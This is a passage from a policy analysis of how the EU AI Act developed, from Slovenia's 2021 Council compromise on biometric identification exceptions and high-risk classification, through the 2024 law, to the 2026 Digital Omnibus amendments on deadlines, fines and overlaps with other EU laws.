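The biggest change was to the exception for threats. The Commission had allowed real-time identification to prevent a terrorist attack or a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety. Slovenia added threats to health and to critical infrastructure, which it defined as whatever is necessary for services essential to vital societal functions or economic activities. It also seems to have dropped "imminent", leaving "specific and substantial", and the word is missing from the Council's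 2022 general approach too. Slovenia's text could have let police scan faces at a railway station if they had good evidence that someone planned to sabotage a nearby substation the following month without endangering anyone, which the Commission's text would not have allowed.

Slovenia also added convicts to the perpetrators and suspects the police could look for. This probably made less difference, since an escaped prisoner convicted of a serious offence is already a perpetrator.

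Slovenia also added "or on their behalf" to the ban and to the definition of law enforcement, which the Commission's proposal had limited to the activities of law enforcement authorities. The addition extended both the ban and its exceptions to others acting for those authorities, though the cover note describes it as a clarification that other actors could also use the systems. Under the Commission's definition, a security company scanning a crowd for the police could have argued that it was not engaged in law enforcement and that the ban did not apply to it. Slovenia's wording meant that the company needed an exception and an authorisation, just as the police did.

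Slovenia tightened the rule on urgent cases. The Commission's proposal had let the police start using the system without authorisation in an emergency and request it during or after use. Slovenia's text required them to request it without undue delay while the system was still in use, and to stop immediately if the authority refused. It did not set a deadline in hours, cover searches that ended before the police had time to file a request, or require the police to delete what they had collected if the authority refused.

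Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation based in London, criticised the changes on the day the text came out. According to Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU* (2021), its criticism was that the Council meant to simplify the rules for mass biometric surveillance by the police, let private actors provide it and widen the situations in which it was allowed. Statewatch quoted the progress report's statement that both the permitted objectives and the authorisation process "have been extended". The milder cover note calls the list of objectives "slightly extended".

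Statewatch was right about the objectives, but "slightly" understates the change if the threat no longer had to be imminent. Its point about private actors is only partly right, because the same words also brought them under the ban. It is unclear what the progress report meant by "extended", but the authorisation process did not become looser. Malgieri and Tiani correctly described the new rule for urgent cases as tighter.

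The main safeguards also remained. Each use had to be strictly necessary, and except in emergencies a judge or an independent authority had to approve it in advance. The police had to weigh the consequences for everyone concerned and respect limits on time, place and the people targeted. No use was allowed unless the member state had passed a law permitting it. Slovenia did not create the separate regime for airports hinted at in the September questions.

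This ban never covered private use for private purposes. A shop that scans customers' faces to spot shoplifters, for example, came under data protection law instead, so some member states asked in September whether companies would end up with wider exceptions than the police. The ban also didn't apply to systems that were exempt because they served national security.

The Council and the Parliament later disagreed sharply about the police exceptions, and in 2023 the Parliament voted for a ban without them. *Remote biometric identification*, a law journal article, sided with the Commission and the Council, arguing that they, unlike the Parliament, had balanced police needs against fundamental rights.

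The 2024 law keeps the exceptions but reverses Slovenia's widening of the threat exception. The threat must again be an imminent one to life or physical safety. Infrastructure appears only in a recital, for cases where disrupting it would put people in imminent danger. The police can still look for convicted people, but the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. The law also keeps "on their behalf" and the duty to stop after a refusal. It closes the gaps in the urgent procedure by setting a 24-hour deadline for the request and requiring the police to delete the data if the authority refuses.

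### How a system becomes high-risk

The cover note says that Slovenia rewrote all of Article 6 to clarify its logic. The new version works as three questions about an AI system:

1. Is it itself a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex II, and do those laws require an outside body to assess it before sale? If so, it is high-risk.
2. Is it meant to be a safety component of such a product, and do those laws require an outside assessment? If so, it is high-risk, even if it is sold separately from the product.
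3. Is its use listed in Annex III? If so, it is high-risk.

A system is not high-risk if the answer to all three questions is no. For cars, aircraft, trains and ships, a yes to the first or second question has little effect because, under Article 2(2), only the Act's review clause applies to them.

Gross's slides use medical devices and recruitment as examples of high risk. Software that looks for tumours in scans is itself a medical device. EU medical device law generally requires an outside body to assess diagnostic software, so this software is high-risk under the first question. A simple device that its manufacturer may certify without an outside body is not high-risk under that question. Software that stops an insulin pump from giving an overdose is a safety component, so the second question applies.

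The new wording introduced an ambiguity. In the Commission's version, the requirement for an outside assessment applied to the pump. Slovenia's text makes the component high-risk "if it is required to undergo" an assessment, and "it" grammatically refers to the AI system. Read literally, the software would not be high-risk if the law required an assessment only of the pump. Recital 30 still refers to an assessment of the product, which suggests that Slovenia did not intend this change.

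A program that filters job applications is neither a product under Annex II nor a component of one, but it is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment and specifically mentions filtering applications. This classification doesn't require evidence that the particular filter is dangerous or that employers rely on it heavily.

The 2024 law returns to the Commission's structure for products, which removes the ambiguity about the pump. For listed uses, it adds the kind of threshold that the justice officials had found lacking. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But systems that profile people are always high-risk, so a filter that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics is still high-risk. The 2026 amendments that postponed the duties for listed uses also postponed those for products,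 to August 2028.

### Changes to the high-risk list

The cover note mentions four changes to Annex III: the addition of digital infrastructure, pollution control and insurance, and the removal of crime analytics. The progress report also mentions the narrower entry on deepfakes. A comparison with the Commission's list shows several more changes.

| Use of AI | Commission, April 2021 | Slovenia, November 2021 | 2024 law |
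| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital infrastructure | Not listed | Listed, whether AI controls it or is a safety component | Narrowed to safety components of critical digital infrastructure |
| Control of emissions and pollution | Not listed | Listed | Dropped |
| Insurance | Not listed | Premiums, underwriting and claims | Narrowed to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Crime analytics on people | Listed | Removed | Still not listed |
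| Detection of deepfakes by police | Listed | Only for law enforcement purposes | Dropped |
| Remote biometric identification | Listed | Only without the person's agreement | Listed without that condition |
| Allocation of tasks to workers | Listed | Only if based on behaviour or personal traits | As in Slovenia's text |
| Education | Admission and assessment of students | All levels of education, and steering the learning process | Kept in substance |

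Recital 34 justifies the entry on pollution by the irreversible damage that accidents can do to health and the environment. But unlike the entry for water and electricity, it has no safety condition, so it could cover a routine controller on a factory chimney as well as the system that prevents a toxic leak. Recital 37 cites financial exclusion and discrimination as reasons for the insurance entry. Slovenia's version of that entry would have covered a car insurer's pricing model, which the high-risk list in the 2024 law leaves out.

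The change on education came from the Netherlands, which had pointed out that "students" might seem to cover only vocational and higher education, although younger pupils are more vulnerable.

Crime analytics meant searching large, unrelated sets of data about people for unknown patterns and hidden relationships. Malta had objected to listing it as high-risk, arguing that the police would spend the time AI saved them on justifying its use. Malta wrongly assumed that high-risk use would need a regulator's permission. The proposal had providers assess most listed systems themselves and required no application from users.

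Malgieri and Tiani feared that crime analytics would produce false correlations and unnecessary arrests without the safeguards. The risk is real, but the removal was limited because Slovenia kept the entries on profiling people during investigations and on predicting offences from profiles. A tool that finds smuggling routes in shipping and phone records would probably no longer be high-risk, while one that uses the same records to profile individual suspects still would be. The 2024 law keeps this division for investigations and bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

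The new deepfake entry would still cover detectives who check whether a video is genuine evidence, but not a police press office that checks a clip before sharing it. The Council had removed the entry by the time of its general approach in December 2022.

Slovenia added "or on their behalf" to the high-risk list's entries for police and border authorities so that they covered contractors, and the 2024 law also covers them. Slovenia also removed the word "assist" from the entry on courts, but the 2024 law restored it.

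Malgieri and Tiani complained that emotion recognition and biometric categorisation were still not classed as high-risk. They were right about most uses, but both the Commission and Slovenia had listed emotion detection by police and border authorities. The 2024 law adds emotion recognition in general and categorisation by sensitive characteristics to the high-risk list, and bans some uses of both.

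### Keeping the lists up to date

Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use to Annex III by delegated act only if the use falls within one of the list's eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the systems already listed. The Commission considers, for example, how many people the system could harm, whether they can opt out of its results, and how reversible the outcome is. The progress report mentions updates to these criteria, but the compromise text adds nothing to them. The Netherlands had wanted implementing acts instead of delegated acts, which would have given member states more control.

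Article 84 of the proposal required the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III needed amending. Slovenia changed this to every 24 months and introduced the same review for Annex I, the list of AI techniques. It also required the Commission to present its findings to the Parliament and the Council, and specified that the reviews would end when the Commission's power to amend the lists expires.

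The cover note calls this a new reporting obligation, which is accurate for the reports and for Annex I but obscures that reviews of Annex III became half as frequent. Malgieri and Tiani praised the change because they believed the Commission would have to update the high-risk list every two years, but it would only have had to assess whether an update was needed.

The 2024 law returns to a yearly review of the high-risk list and extends that review to the list of banned practices. It keeps Slovenia's requirement to report the findings but drops the review of AI techniques along with Annex I. The Commission may now also remove uses from the high-risk list, which neither its own proposal nor Slovenia's text allowed.

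## The progress report, the open issues and the handover to France

The telecommunications ministers had a progress report on the AI Act before them when they met on 3 December 2021, four days after Slovenia circulated its compromise text. A presidency writes such a report to account for its six months and to list unsolved problems for its successor.

### The meeting of 3 December

According to the Council of the EU's summary of the meeting, ministers "took stock of progress" on the AI Act. They adopted no position on it but agreed a general approach on NIS2, a directive that would replace the EU's rules on the security of network and information systems.

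The difference was probably due more to the age of the files than to how Slovenia handled them. The Commission had proposed NIS2 in December 2020, four months before the AI Act. Two proposals that came after the AI Act, on digital identity and on the EU's digital targets for 2030, also got no further than a discussion of progress.

Koritnik said he was happy that the presidency had "successfully produced the first partial compromise proposal". Judging from the initial reactions, he thought "we are heading in the right direction". There had been little time for reactions, since the text had first been on the working party's agenda three days earlier. He also said the text covered the requirements for high-risk systems. It covered which systems are high-risk, but Slovenia had left the requirements themselves, in Articles 8 to 15, for France to redraft.

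### Where the report and the text differ

The presidency finished the progress report a week before the compromise text, and the two differ in places. On general purpose AI, the Council of the EU's report stresses that anyone who gives such a system a purpose and markets it for that purpose becomes its provider, because the original developer may have little or no influence over whether the resulting product complies. The cover note to the compromise text stresses instead that a general purpose system does not trigger any duties by itself. Both describe Article 52a fairly, but a minister who read only the report could easily have missed that the original developer has no duties.

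The report mentions digital infrastructure and environmental protection as additions to the high-risk list but leaves out insurance. It also says the presidency had "refined" the list of AI techniques in Annex I, but the compromise text left that list unchanged. Perhaps the presidency added insurance and gave up on changing Annex I in the last week of November, but neither document explains the differences.

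### From Slovenia to France and the Czech Republic

Slovenia's last step was to collect more comments. A Council of the EU document that reached the Austrian government on 3 December requests comments and wording suggestions on Articles 30 to 85 and Annexes V to IX. Together with October's request on Articles 1 to 29, this covered every article of the proposal.

France took over the presidency in January 2022. The working party discussed the Slovenian text in detail on 11 January, and on 13 January France circulated a redraft of Articles 8 to 15 and of Annex IV, which sets out what technical documentation must contain. In the Council cover note, France wrote that it had resumed the drafting "where the SI Presidency left off". Slovenia's October request had already covered Articles 8 to 15, which probably helped France produce its text so quickly. Delegations had five days to read the redraft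 before the next meeting.

France worked through the later articles over the following months. The Czech Republic took over the presidency in July 2022 and brought the member states to a general approach that December, a year after the progress report. The Council then negotiated with the Parliament, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU has since amended the Act, mainly because preparations for the high-risk rules were late. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June. Their amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on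 24 July and entered into force three days later. Without it, the duties for the uses listed in Annex III would have started on 2 August.

| Rule | Date in the 2024 law | Date now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
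| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will last longer for some systems than the table suggests. If a system is already on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment filter in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements. But if the filter is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030.

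The Omnibus is also relevant to all four open issues in Slovenia's progress report. The report attributes these issues to "many delegations" or "several Member States" without naming any.

### Requirements that were vague or impossible to meet

Many delegations found the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 too vague. They wanted practical guidance, for example on what makes data good enough and how much users need to know about a system. They also wanted to discuss how the requirements would relate to the technical standards still to come.

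Other requirements were clear but too strict. The Commission's proposal required the data used to train, validate and test a system to be "free of errors and complete". A developer training software to find tumours might use 100,000 scans labelled by radiologists, and some of those labels are bound to be wrong. The Council of the EU's report describes the requirement as almost impossible to meet in most scenarios. Several delegations accepted it as a goal but not an absolute duty. The proposal also put breaches of the data requirements in its highest band of fines, along with the banned practices.

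France's redraft required data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". It also let providers balance conflicting requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, and required them to manage only the risks they could reasonably reduce through the system's design or through information for users.

The 2024 law keeps France's wording on data and adds that the system's intended purpose determines how complete and error-free the data must be. The Omnibus does not change this rule. The rule settles the complaint about strictness but makes the one about vagueness harder to answer, because the tumour software's developer still doesn't know how many wrong labels are too many. Article 13 of the Council of the EU's final text also still requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", one of the phrases that delegations had wanted guidance on in 2021.

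Technical standards were supposed to fill in such details. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

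The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The member states had identified this problem in 2021, and the EU still had not solved it when the rules were about to start.

### Responsibilities along the value chain

Several member states pointed out that providers would carry most of the duties, even though firms often build and sell an AI system together and their roles are hard to separate. They suggested reconsidering how responsibilities were divided. Slovenia's text had already moved duties to firms that repurpose a system, but it did not oblige the original developer to help them.

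The 2024 law requires this help. For example, if a recruitment agency turns a chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants, the chatbot's provider must help the agency.

The Omnibus makes this duty more specific. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's text, the help must include, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
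- information about known limitations and the ways in which the system fails;
- technical access, for example for testing.

The Omnibus also adds AI models to the supplies that require a written agreement between a high-risk provider and its supplier, and it introduces fines for breaching either duty. These changes favour firms that take on the provider's role.

But the chatbot's provider doesn't have to help the agency under this rule if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Omnibus keeps this exception from the 2024 law. Since a sentence in the terms of use might be enough, many developers will probably include one. The agency would then have to rely on the separate duties of model providers under Article 53, or find another supplier.

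### Costs and fines for small firms

Some member states thought the compliance rules were too complex. They argued that small companies often could not absorb the costs, though large ones might. These states wanted simpler rules and more support, particularly for start-ups, and thought the proposed fines might be excessive for small firms.

For a breach of the data requirements, the proposal allowed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory have been fined six times that amount, while the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion was 6%. Authorities would have had to consider a firm's size when setting the fine, but the maximum was the same for a start-up as for a firm with a turnover of €500 million.

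The 2024 law lowers the maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so the start-up's maximum is now €150,000. The law also makes paperwork easier. France had proposed letting small firms submit equivalent documentation if an authority approved it. Article 11 of the final law instead lets them use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce. Article 17 requires quality management proportionate to the provider's size, and Article 63 lets microenterprises, the smallest firms, meet parts of that duty in a simplified way.

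The Omnibus extends the simplified quality management to all small and medium-sized firms that have no partner or linked companies. It also extends several of the concessions to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as medium-sized. They can use the simplified form, and the lower maximum fine now applies to them, except for banned practices. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules falls from €15 million to €3 million.

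Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought time. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She is largely right that the changes to the requirements are cosmetic. A small firm can describe its data on a shorter form, but the data has to meet the same standard. The change to fines is more than cosmetic, though, and firms that would not have been ready by August 2026 have gained sixteen months.

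### Overlap with other EU laws

Many delegations also worried that firms would face conflicting duties, because AI systems already had to comply with other EU laws. The progress report lists the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Law Enforcement Directive (which governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data), the common framework for EU product laws and the general product safety rules. Delegations wanted the Act to build on the requirements in these laws.

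The 2024 law mostly does this by letting firms combine procedures. The manufacturer of a medical device that contains high-risk AI can write one set of technical documentation for both laws and add the Act's quality management requirements to its existing system. The proposal let banks meet some duties through financial services law, and the 2024 law extends that option to insurers.

The Omnibus goes further for products. It removes machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Previously, a robot arm with an AI system that stops it when a worker comes too close fell under both sets of rules. The change is a step from the single horizontal law that ministers backed in October 2021 towards the sector-by-sector approach that the Czech Republic had wanted the EU to take more seriously.

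Other products stay under both laws, but by August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law protects people at least as well. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft as examples. The press release refers to "implementing acts", but the Omnibus provides for delegated acts, which the Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission's decisions on each product will determine how much the overlap shrinks.

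The changes on data protection are smaller. Some users of high-risk systems, including public authorities, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. The Omnibus lets them copy or refer to relevant parts of the assessment they have already made under the GDPR or, for the police, under the Law Enforcement Directive.

The two laws can also conflict. A provider may need to know applicants' ethnic origin to check whether its system discriminates against a minority, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. The 2024 law made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, with strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this exception to users of those systems and to providers and users of other AI, if the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
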